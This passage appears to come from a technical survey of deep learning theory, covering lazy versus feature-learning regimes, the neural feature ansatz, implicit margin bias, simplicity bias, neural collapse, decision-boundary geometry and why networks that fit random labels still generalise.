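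Jacot and colleagues point out that these tiny shifts still matter collectively, so the lower layers contribute to what the network learns. Simon and colleagues note that researchers define feature learning differently but agree that it requires the hidden activations for a given input to change. These activations do not change in the infinite-width limit.

### How the output scale makes representations move

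Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any network, wide or not, trains lazily if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor $\alpha$. This happens because small changes in the weights then produce large changes in the output.

A network with two weights, $p$ and $q$, is enough to see this. Its output for the input 1 is $\alpha(pq - 1)$, and both weights start at 1, so the initial output is zero. If the target is 3, the weights stay equal during training and stop when $p^2 = 1 + 3/\alpha$. They end at 1.05 with $\alpha = 30$ and at 5.57 with $\alpha = 0.1$. The hidden activation for this input is $p$, so the representation grows by 5% in the first case and more than fivefold in the second. The tangent kernel, $\alpha^2(p^2 + q^2)$, grows by 10% in the first case and becomes 31 times as large in the second.

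Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time the weights move a distance proportional to $1/\alpha$, and that their path differs from the linearised one by an amount proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. Changing the size of the initial weights can have the same effect as changing $\alpha$. In a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Saxe and colleagues started with small weights, so their network was far from lazy training. In the earlier example, the kernel for the component with a target of 3 grows by a factor of 3,000.

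Simon and colleagues trained a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with two-dimensional inputs and three hidden ReLU neurons. With an output scale of 0.1, the student's hidden weights grew a great deal and gathered around the three directions of the teacher's neurons. With a scale of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. Researchers call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

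Someone inspecting the hidden weights would find the teacher's three features in the rich student, but little more than the random directions set by the seed in the lazy student, because the learned part of the lazy student's function lies in many small adjustments.

The demonstration follows an earlier experiment by Chizat and colleagues, who varied the size of the initial weights instead of the output scale. Their networks reached almost zero training loss in both regimes. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, error on new examples increased as the initial weights grew.

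Chizat and colleagues also tested widened versions of the image classifiers VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 89.7% accuracy on test images for VGG-11 and 91.0% for ResNet-18. With an output scale of ten million, which made training almost perfectly lazy, accuracy fell to 61.7% and 56.7%. Some methods that use fixed, untrained features reach 82% to 84%. However, the comparison overstates the value of changing representations during training, because the lazy networks also fit their training data poorly, classifying only 61% and 55% of the training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to an optimisation problem that is numerically hard to solve. Another group reached 77.4% with a linearised network designed to avoid this difficulty, which is still well below ordinary training.

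Very wide networks can also learn features if engineers change how the output scales with width. Dividing the sum over neurons by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ reduces each neuron's influence, so tiny shifts no longer add up to a useful change in the output. Every neuron then has to move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens. Simon and colleagues describe an extension of this idea to deep networks, the maximal update parameterisation. They report that, among the ways of scaling a network's settings with its width, those that neither diverge nor leave the output unchanged lead to one of two limits, in which features either stay frozen or evolve.

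This result has been useful in practice. Under the maximal update parameterisation, the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small model and apply it to a large one. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths engineers use.

Lazy training may also describe part of current practice. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear in the weights. That would fit Kwok and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning is generally less sensitive to small changes than training from scratch.

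Calculations are much easier in the lazy limit than in the rich one. In the rich limit, theorists use dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the individual neurons with a few averages that evolve predictably. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that this theory describes feature learning only implicitly. It gives equations that the averages must satisfy together but does not specify which features gradient descent will find.

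### The neural feature ansatz

In the teacher-student experiment, the researchers knew the right features in advance because they had built the teacher. For photographs or medical records nobody has such a list, and it would help to have a rule that relates the features in a network's weights to something measurable. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed one that they call the neural feature ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) For the first layer of a trained network, it states that

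$$W_1^\top W_1 \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^\top$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The matrix on the left records how strongly the first layer amplifies each direction in the input. The gradients on the right are with respect to the input, not the weights, so they measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose a network has learned the function $3x_1 + x_2$. Its input gradient is $(3, 1)$ everywhere, and the matrix on the right is

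$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is large along the direction $(3, 1)$ and zero along the perpendicular direction $(1, -3)$. The ansatz therefore predicts that the first layer amplifies the first direction and ignores the second. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose the same relation for deeper layers, using gradients with respect to each layer's input.

They trained networks to detect four attributes in photographs of celebrities, including smiles and neckties, and the correlation between the two sides of the formula ranged from 0.97 to 0.998. On 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. In these experiments, they reduced the influence of the random initialisation by starting the first layer near zero and subtracting the initial weights before making the comparison. This is reasonable for testing what training adds, but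 the match may be looser for the complete weights of a network with an ordinary initialisation.

The gradient matrix can show what a classifier relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs of people with 90.79% accuracy, but both sides of the formula highlighted the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. Computing the gradient matrix requires only the network's outputs and their gradients, so an investigator can estimate which input features the first layer emphasises without inspecting its weights.

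The linear network of Saxe and colleagues has an exact solution, so we can use it to check the formula. For a component of strength $a$, the left-hand matrix contains $p^2$, which equals $a$, while the right-hand matrix contains $a^2$. Components of strength 3 and 1 therefore appear in the ratio 3 to 1 on the left and 9 to 1 on the right. The directions are the same, but the proportions match only after taking the square root of the right-hand matrix.

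Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the ansatz holds with the power $1/L$ in a linear network with $L$ layers of weights, if the layers start in balance with one another. If they start out of balance, the relation still emerges over time when training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. They also constructed networks with nonlinear neurons that violate the ansatz even when they fit their training data arbitrarily closely.

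The relation is a good approximation in many networks but not a general law. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square-root version and notes that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and depends on the initialisation, architecture, data and training procedure. Simon and colleagues call the ansatz "heuristic and inexact", though they find its predictions of the most amplified directions strikingly accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved it only for special procedures that train one layer at a time. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a relation from a different starting point, for networks trained with weight decay. This relation applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix.

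Even if the ansatz were exact, it would not predict what a network will learn, because both sides of the formula describe the trained network, and calculating the right-hand side requires the function that network has learned. Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the ansatz into a learning procedure. They fitted a kernel method to the data, used its gradient matrix to reweight the inputs, and repeated these two steps. The resulting "recursive feature machines" achieved state-of-the-art results on two collections of tabular datasets. This is good evidence that reweighting inputs by their influence is an effective way to learn features, but weaker evidence that gradient descent does the same thing inside a network.

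### Solvable models with nonlinear neurons

The linear network learns features but can compute only linear functions, while the lazy network computes nonlinear functions without learning features. Theorists have found several models that learn features and compute nonlinear functions, mostly by making strong assumptions about the data.

In the most common kind of model, the inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, and the right answer depends on them only through one direction $w$ (a single-index target) or a few directions (a multi-index target). A simple single-index target is $y = (w\cdot x)^2 - 1$, where $w$ has length 1. No individual input is correlated with $y$, because the answer is the same for $x$ and $-x$. But products of inputs are. If we weight each product by the answer and average, we get

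$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x\,x^\top\big] = 2\,w\,w^\top$$

This matrix has the value 2 along $w$ and zero in every perpendicular direction, so its leading direction is the feature the network needs. With 100 inputs, finding $w$ means estimating 100 numbers. A kernel method, which fixes its features before using the target values, has to estimate a coefficient for each of the 5,050 products of two inputs. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks can learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods need.

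Networks with quadratic activations are another solvable model. If every hidden neuron squares its input and the network adds the results, the output is $x^\top W^\top W x$, so the function depends on the weights only through the matrix $W^\top W$. Training then amounts to estimating a matrix, for which statisticians already have good tools. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) reviews what research on this model implies about trained weights. When such a network has learned features, a few eigenvalues of its weight matrices stand apart from the others. These correspond to directions that carry information about the task, and the rest are learned noise that an engineer could remove. Researchers later found a similar pattern in simplified models of attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words.

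An investigator who has only the weights can use these models as a guide to what to look for and which part to disregard. Their weakness is that the theorist chooses in advance the structure that the network has to learn. Real photographs do not consist of independent random numbers, and nobody knows beforehand whether recognising a cow depends on a small set of directions. Most of the solved networks also have only two layers, so they cannot show how a later layer builds new features out of those in an earlier one, which is the part of deep learning that most needs explaining.

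In their April 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues conclude that each of these models covers part of nonlinear learning and that "no unified framework has emerged". The first open problem they list is finding a solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026), published in June, still describes training deeper networks on complex data as an open challenge. *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) presents lazy and rich training as two regions of one process. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026) concerns shallow networks and simple functions. No generally accepted theory appears to have followed the survey.

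The most developed recent attempt at several layers is the one by Dandi and colleagues, first released in May 2026. They assume that the initial weights are small and that each layer's are much smaller than those of the layer before. Under this assumption the layers learn one after another, and the neurons within a layer hardly affect each other. The early growth of each neuron's weights then depends mainly on the matrix

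$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,z_i\,z_i^\top$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of example $i$ in the previous layer. This is the same answer-weighted average as in the single-index example, with the current representation in place of the raw input. Weights grow exponentially along its eigenvectors, and fastest along those with the largest eigenvalues, much as the strongest component grows fastest in the linear network.

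Dandi and colleagues replace training with a calculation based on this matrix. For each layer, they keep only the leading eigenvectors of $C$ and pass the result through random weights and a nonlinearity. This produces the representation from which they calculate the next layer's $C$. A feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the answer exceeds the noise from having a limited number of examples. This noise is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of examples.

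They illustrate the advantage of depth with an artificial task in which the answer depends on a few intermediate features, each a quadratic function of the inputs. With $d$ inputs and about $\sqrt{d}$ intermediate features, a fixed kernel method needs on the order of $d^4$ examples to do better than guessing, while the layer-by-layer calculation needs on the order of $d^{2.5}$. For 100 inputs, that is 100 million examples against 100,000, ignoring constant factors. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped at about the predicted point. Their analysis also suggests that deep recursive feature machines would need on the order of $d^4$ examples, like a fixed kernel. This makes sense because such a machine starts by fitting a predictor, and the gradients of a predictor no better than guessing contain little information about the right features.

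Dandi and colleagues tested their method on real photographs by having it separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. When training data and training time were both limited, it made fewer errors than gradient descent applied one layer at a time. The number of examples needed for individual features to appear was also close to the prediction. They present the calculation as a "tractable surrogate" for deep learning, and its derivation covers only the early part of training. The calculation also leaves out how later layers can alter what earlier ones learn when all the layers change together, as they do in ordinary training.

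## Theory of where training places decision boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its top two scores are equal. Training examples constrain the boundary only loosely, because it has to pass between examples of different classes but can run anywhere in the gap.

In a training set of four points in the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 2) are positive, and (−1, 0) and (0, −2) are negative. A linear classifier without a bias term (a constant added to the score) computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and labels a point positive if the result is above zero. It classifies all four points correctly whenever both weights are positive, so infinitely many boundaries fit the data. The weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) both fit the training points perfectly, but they classify the point (1, −1) differently, with scores of −1 and 1 respectively.

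The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. For a linear classifier that gets every example right, it is

$$\gamma(w) = \min_n \frac{y_n\, w\cdot x_n}{\|w\|}$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. With the weights (1, 2), the point (0, 2) is 1.79 from the boundary but (1, 0) is only 0.45 away, so the margin is 0.45. With the weights (2, 1), both points are 0.89 away. This is the largest possible margin, since turning the boundary in either direction brings it closer to one of them.

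### The slow approach to the largest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier heads for the largest margin, although the margin appears nowhere in the loss. They assumed that some linear boundary classifies the training data perfectly. Their main case is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u = y\,w\cdot x$ is positive for a right answer. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. With a small enough fixed learning rate and any starting point, they follow

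$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a value of $u$ of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates.

This happens because the loss is close to $e^{-u}$ for large $u$, so each update is approximately a sum of the training examples, weighted by $e^{-u}$. As the weights grow, examples far from the boundary lose their influence exponentially faster than the nearest ones. Eventually only the nearest examples, the support vectors, determine the direction of the weights.

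In the four-point example, suppose that training starts with both weights at zero. Every example then has equal influence, and the first step points along (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2). The value of $u$ for (0, 2) is now four times as large as for (1, 0), so (0, 2) has less influence on the next step and $w_1$ starts to catch up. With infinitely small steps, and the loss summed over the four points, the weights satisfy

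$$w_1 + e^{w_1} = 1 + 2t, \qquad 2w_2 + e^{2w_2} = 1 + 8t$$

Solving these equations at several times gives the following path.

| Training time $t$ | Loss | $w_1/w_2$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000013 | 1.83 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 0.89 |

The two weights are equal at about $t = 2.15$. The classifier puts (1, −1) in the negative class if training stops before then, and in the positive class if it stops later. In both cases it has made no errors on the training points since the first step, so the class of (1, −1) depends on the stopping time, and neither the training accuracy nor the theorem about the limit determines it.

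The last part of the path is very slow, and the ratio reaches 1.9 only at about $t = 140$ billion. In this example $\hat{w}$ is (1, 0.5) and the remainder settles near (0.69, 1.04), where the second component is larger. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\log t$ is only 13.8, so the remainder still affects the direction. Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ and the distance to the maximum-margin direction in proportion to $1/\log t$. They suggest that this helps explain why training often continues to improve a network after it has stopped making errors on the training data.

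Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the gap can shrink as fast as $\log(t)/\sqrt{t}$ if the learning rate grows to compensate for the vanishing gradient. The limit also depends on the loss and the optimiser. The same paper showed that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the maximum margin. If the loss in the four-point example fell like $1/u$, the ratio of the weights would settle at about 1.26 instead of 2. Soudry and colleagues add that an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, has a different implicit bias.

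### Why networks may miss the largest margin

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with hidden layers. Their condition is that multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$:

$$\Phi(c\,\theta; x) = c^L\,\Phi(\theta; x)$$

A network $\Phi$ with this property is homogeneous. A ReLU network with $L$ layers has it if the network contains no bias terms. If all the weights doubled, a bias added at the end would only double too, while the rest of the output would grow by a factor of $2^L$. Scaling the weights of a homogeneous network leaves its decision boundary in place, so Lyu and Li compare networks by their normalised margin:

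$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n\, y_n\,\Phi(\theta; x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

They proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The proof covers ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, but for ordinary gradient descent it requires a smoother nonlinearity.

The normalised margin measures output per unit of weight, not distance from the decision boundary. In a fully connected ReLU network, it gives a lower bound on that distance for the training examples. The bound rises as the normalised margin grows, but the true distance may be much larger.

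Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising. With a learning rate that grew as the loss shrank, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below $10^{-800}$, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic. The margin also rose in networks with bias terms, which the proof does not cover.

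A margin that keeps rising may still stop short of the maximum. Lyu and Li proved that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,\Phi(\theta; x_n) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } n$$

At a stationary point, no small change in the weights improves the solution to first order. For a linear classifier, this guarantees the largest margin, because the problem is convex and every stationary point of a convex problem is a global optimum. For a network with hidden layers, the constraints are not convex, so stationary points can be poor solutions.

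Suppose a network with two layers of weights and ReLU neurons is trained on two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class. One hidden neuron with incoming weights of (0, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2 gives both inputs an output of 1, and its squared weights add up to 8. Two hidden neurons with incoming weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and outgoing weights of 1 produce the same outputs by each responding to one input, and their squared weights add up to 4. The solution with two neurons therefore has twice the normalised margin.

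But suppose at the start of training one neuron responds to both inputs and the others respond to neither. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every example has no gradient, so the others never change. The first neuron turns towards (0, 1), and the network converges to the solution with half the margin.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that such failures don't require a specially chosen starting point. For some datasets, gradient flow from random initial weights has a positive probability of leading a two-layer ReLU network to a direction that is not even a local optimum. They also showed that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the largest margin, and that a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches at least a local optimum if, in the limit, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input for every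 training example. The network in the two-input example violates this condition because the weights of the neurons that never change become negligible relative to those of the neuron that grows.

### Reliance on the simplest feature

Other evidence suggests that ordinary training may not come close to the largest margin. If several features each predict the class, a boundary that uses all of them can be further from the examples than a boundary that uses one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew every feature and tested which ones networks used.

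They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. For a linear feature, positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative ones on the other, so a single cut separates them. For what they call a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each feature alone was enough to classify every example.

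Shah and colleagues tested whether a network used a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer carried information about the class. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, but shuffling the linear feature left them no better than chance. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The complex features were learnable, since networks trained without the linear feature used them to reach 100% accuracy.

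Each image in a second dataset had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard image classifiers learned to classify the images by the digit alone. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

This preference can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the linear feature was noisy and could correctly classify at most 95% of examples, while the other features, with seven slabs each, were perfect predictors. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data, compared with 100% without it.

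These results concern a different stage of training from the margin theorems they seem to contradict. Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for a network with one hidden layer after a small, fixed number of steps, when the weights on the linear feature exceed those on a 3-slab feature by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Soudry's and Lyu's theorems describe training that never ends. Stagewise learning could make the early preference persist, because once a feature fits the data, little error remains from which to learn the others. The network may also be approaching a stationary point with a small margin.

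The datasets in these experiments are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same bias explains failures on natural images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues responded to the earlier reliance on partly synthetic data by proposing a rigorous definition of the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### Neural collapse in the last layer

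In the last layer, researchers have found a pattern regular enough to determine the decision boundary almost completely. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) examined image classifiers late in training, when the networks no longer made errors on the training images but the loss was still falling. They measured the activations that feed into the final layer of weights, using seven datasets and three families of architecture.

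The activations for training images of the same class converged towards their mean. These class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and spread out until the angle between every pair, measured at the centre, was the same and as wide as possible. The resulting shape is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so the angle is 120° for three classes and 96.4° for ten.

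The final layer's weights for each class also lined up with that class's mean. The network therefore came to assign each input to the class whose mean was nearest to the input's activation, which puts the boundary between two classes halfway between their means. Papyan and colleagues call the whole pattern neural collapse. Apart from the simplex's size and orientation, the pattern depends only on the number of classes, so anyone who knows the training recipe can predict it without training the network.

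The prediction covers only the last layer. Finding the boundary among images also requires knowing which images the earlier layers map to the midpoint. Suppose a network has one input, with training examples at −1 and 1, and its earlier layers map these to −1 and 1 in the last hidden layer. Collapse is complete, and the boundary in that layer is at 0. But the earlier layers could map an input of 0 to that boundary, or an input of 0.9, or several different inputs. Two networks can therefore collapse perfectly and still have different boundaries between the same examples.

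Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not show the same collapse on test images. It also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data accompanies worse performance on new data. Papyan and colleagues had seen test accuracy and robustness improve as collapse progressed, but the timing alone does not show that collapse caused the improvement.

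### Boundaries in trained image classifiers

Researchers can also locate boundaries by testing a trained network on many inputs. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, chose three CIFAR-10 training images at random and recorded the network's predictions across the plane through them, where each point is a blend of the three images. To compare two networks, they sampled 2,500 points in each of 500 such planes and counted how often both networks predicted the same class.

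The following table gives this agreement between runs of the same architecture with different seeds. SGD is gradient descent on random batches, and SAM modifies it to favour weights around which the loss stays low.

| Architecture | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
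| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Somepalli and colleagues describe the boundaries as reproducible. They found lower agreement between different families of architecture than within one, except that the convolutional networks all had similar boundaries. Still, two ResNet-18 runs that each classify 95% of test images correctly disagree on about one in six of the blends of images. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in reproducibility between architectures. MLP-Mixer is more accurate than the vision transformer, but its boundaries vary more from run to run.

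Reproducibility also depends on width. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained ResNet-18 variants of different widths. Variants that were barely wide enough to fit the data divided the planes into many small regions that changed with the seed. Much narrower and much wider variants had smoother boundaries that varied less.

Far from the data, the boundaries had little structure. When Somepalli and colleagues replaced the three photographs with images of random pixels, DenseNet classified every input as a bird, and the vision transformer classified every input as either a frog or a car. They proved that any network whose output varies smoothly enough must give nearly the same output for most random images. A theory that describes boundaries across all possible inputs would therefore mostly cover images that nobody is likely to show the network.

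A plane through three photographs can make a boundary look further away than it is. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the closest boundary to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the closest boundary in a direction perpendicular to the first, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. When they sampled random directions between the ones they had found, the boundary usually remained close. An image can therefore be in the middle of a wide region in Somepalli's plots and still be close to a boundary in dozens of other directions.

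Paiton and colleagues found that the distances and curvatures of decision boundaries were similar across seeds and across two ResNet architectures. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. It had a much larger effect than architecture or test accuracy. The similarity between the two architectures is compatible with Somepalli and colleagues' finding that architecture matters, because both were convolutional, and Somepalli and colleagues had found that convolutional networks resemble one another.

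Their measurements also show that the input space is far from having the symmetry of perfect neural collapse, in which every class is equally close to every other in the last layer. Around real images, some wrong classes were much more common than others, and adversarial training made the mixture more even for eight of the ten classes.

Flat slices can also mislead because two regions that look separate in a plane may be connected outside it. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tests a related property, whether the set of images that a network assigns to one class has holes. The test takes a closed loop of images that all receive the same label and tries to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. A search with a fixed budget succeeded for all 2,000 loops in trained networks, and for 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights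 that were adjusted to make their average class scores comparable.

Training seems to produce regions in which loops are much easier to fill than in the regions of a random network, at least for the one architecture and dataset in this comparison. A search with a larger budget might have filled the 643 loops that this one could not, so these failures do not show that the regions of random networks have holes.

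## Theory of why trained networks generalise

Many decision boundaries fit the same training examples, and a theory of generalisation has to explain why training usually finds one that also classifies new examples correctly.

### Networks that fit random labels

The classical explanation is based on capacity, the range of functions that a learner can represent. Suppose a network can compute only $K$ different functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of every one of them on new examples exceeds its error rate on the $n$ training examples by at most

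$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A learner with few functions to choose from is unlikely to find one that fits the training data by luck, so its training performance is a good guide to its performance on new data.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) studied networks for which this bound is useless. One was a small version of the Inception architecture with 1,649,402 weights, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. At 32 bits per weight, the bound is about 19, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

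Training might reach only a small, simple part of this set of functions, so that calculation alone does not refute the capacity explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing every label with a random class. Random labels have no pattern, so a learner confined to simple functions could not fit them. The networks fitted them almost perfectly with the same hyperparameters.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
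|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With true labels, all three networks classified every training image correctly. A guarantee that ignores the labels must hold whether they are true or random. With random labels, Inception's accuracy was 90 percentage points lower on new images than on the training images, so no such guarantee can rule out a drop that large. Such a guarantee therefore cannot explain why the drop was only 14 points with true labels. The same argument applies to uniform stability, a classical measure of how much replacing one training example can change a learning algorithm's result in the worst case. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm has no simple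 model class and generalises well anyway.

Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques added to discourage overfitting, does not explain why the networks generalise. The true-label results in the table come from runs without weight decay or random cropping of the images. Adding both raised Inception's test accuracy to 89.05%, a useful improvement but a small part of its total gain over guessing.

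One can easily show that weights exist that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer ReLU network that can fit any labels for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, using $2n + d$ weights, or about 103,000 for CIFAR-10. The network projects every example onto a line and gives each one its own neuron, which switches on just before that example's position. Moving along the line, one can set each neuron's outgoing weight to correct the output for its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. Surprisingly, ordinary gradient descent also found weights that fit random labels, and took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

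Networks can also fit noise and learn real patterns in the same training run. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Networks can learn something about the images even when all the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help a network learn a new task, but it can also hurt because the later layers become too specialised.

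### What the kernel predicts about test error

In lazy training, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays fixed, and theorists can calculate the average test error from the kernel and the data. The kernel and the distribution of inputs together determine a list of patterns, which are functions of the input. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that measures how easily the network learns it. The function to be learned is a sum of these patterns with coefficients $v_i$. After training on $n$ examples until the error on them is zero, the network has recovered, on average, a fraction $r_i$ of pattern $i$:

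$$r_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i r_i = n$$

The fractions add up to the number of examples, so the patterns compete for a fixed budget. The average squared error on new examples is approximately

$$E = \frac{n}{n - \sum_i r_i^2}\left[\sum_i (1-r_i)^2 v_i^2 + \sigma^2\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of any noise in the labels.

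Suppose 10 strong patterns have an eigenvalue of 1, 1,000 weak patterns have an eigenvalue of 0.01, and there are 100 training examples. Then $\kappa$ is 0.1, and the network recovers 91% of each strong pattern and 9% of each weak one. If the target is a single strong pattern with a coefficient of 1, the test error is 0.01. If it is a single weak pattern with the same coefficient, the error is 0.99, barely better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. Random labels are pure noise, with every $v_i$ at zero and $\sigma^2$ at 1, and give an error of 1.20. The network fits all 100 training examples in each case.

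The formula accounts for the random-label experiment, at least in the lazy limit. The network and the number of examples stay the same, but the test error depends on how well the target matches the patterns the kernel favours.

It also explains how adding weights can reduce the test error. If a network can represent $P$ equally strong patterns and $P$ is larger than $n$, the factor in front of the brackets equals $1/(1 - n/P)$. With 100 examples, this factor is 11 for a network with 110 patterns and only 1.11 for one with 1,000. A network that is barely large enough to fit its data therefore amplifies noise far more than a much larger one does. Researchers call this rise and fall of the test error double descent.

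Simon and colleagues report that such calculations are accurate for networks close to the lazy limit, and that applying them to realistic data helps explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. For ordinary networks, which learn features, the calculations often overestimate how many examples are needed. The formula could use the finished network's kernel instead, but this would require training the network before making the prediction.

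### Guessing weights instead of training them

Outside the lazy limit, many researchers attribute generalisation to an implicit bias of gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with linear models. Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Every gradient is a multiple of the input, so gradient descent from zero can only reach multiples of (1, 2). It ends at (1, 2), the only multiple that fits, which is also the shortest weight vector that fits.

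The volume hypothesis holds that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. If so, any reasonable method of finding weights that fit the data would usually find ones that generalise well. To test this, researchers draw weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly, a procedure known as guess and check.

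Guess and check is only practical for tiny training sets. If a random network's outputs were like coin tosses, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 would take more than four billion.

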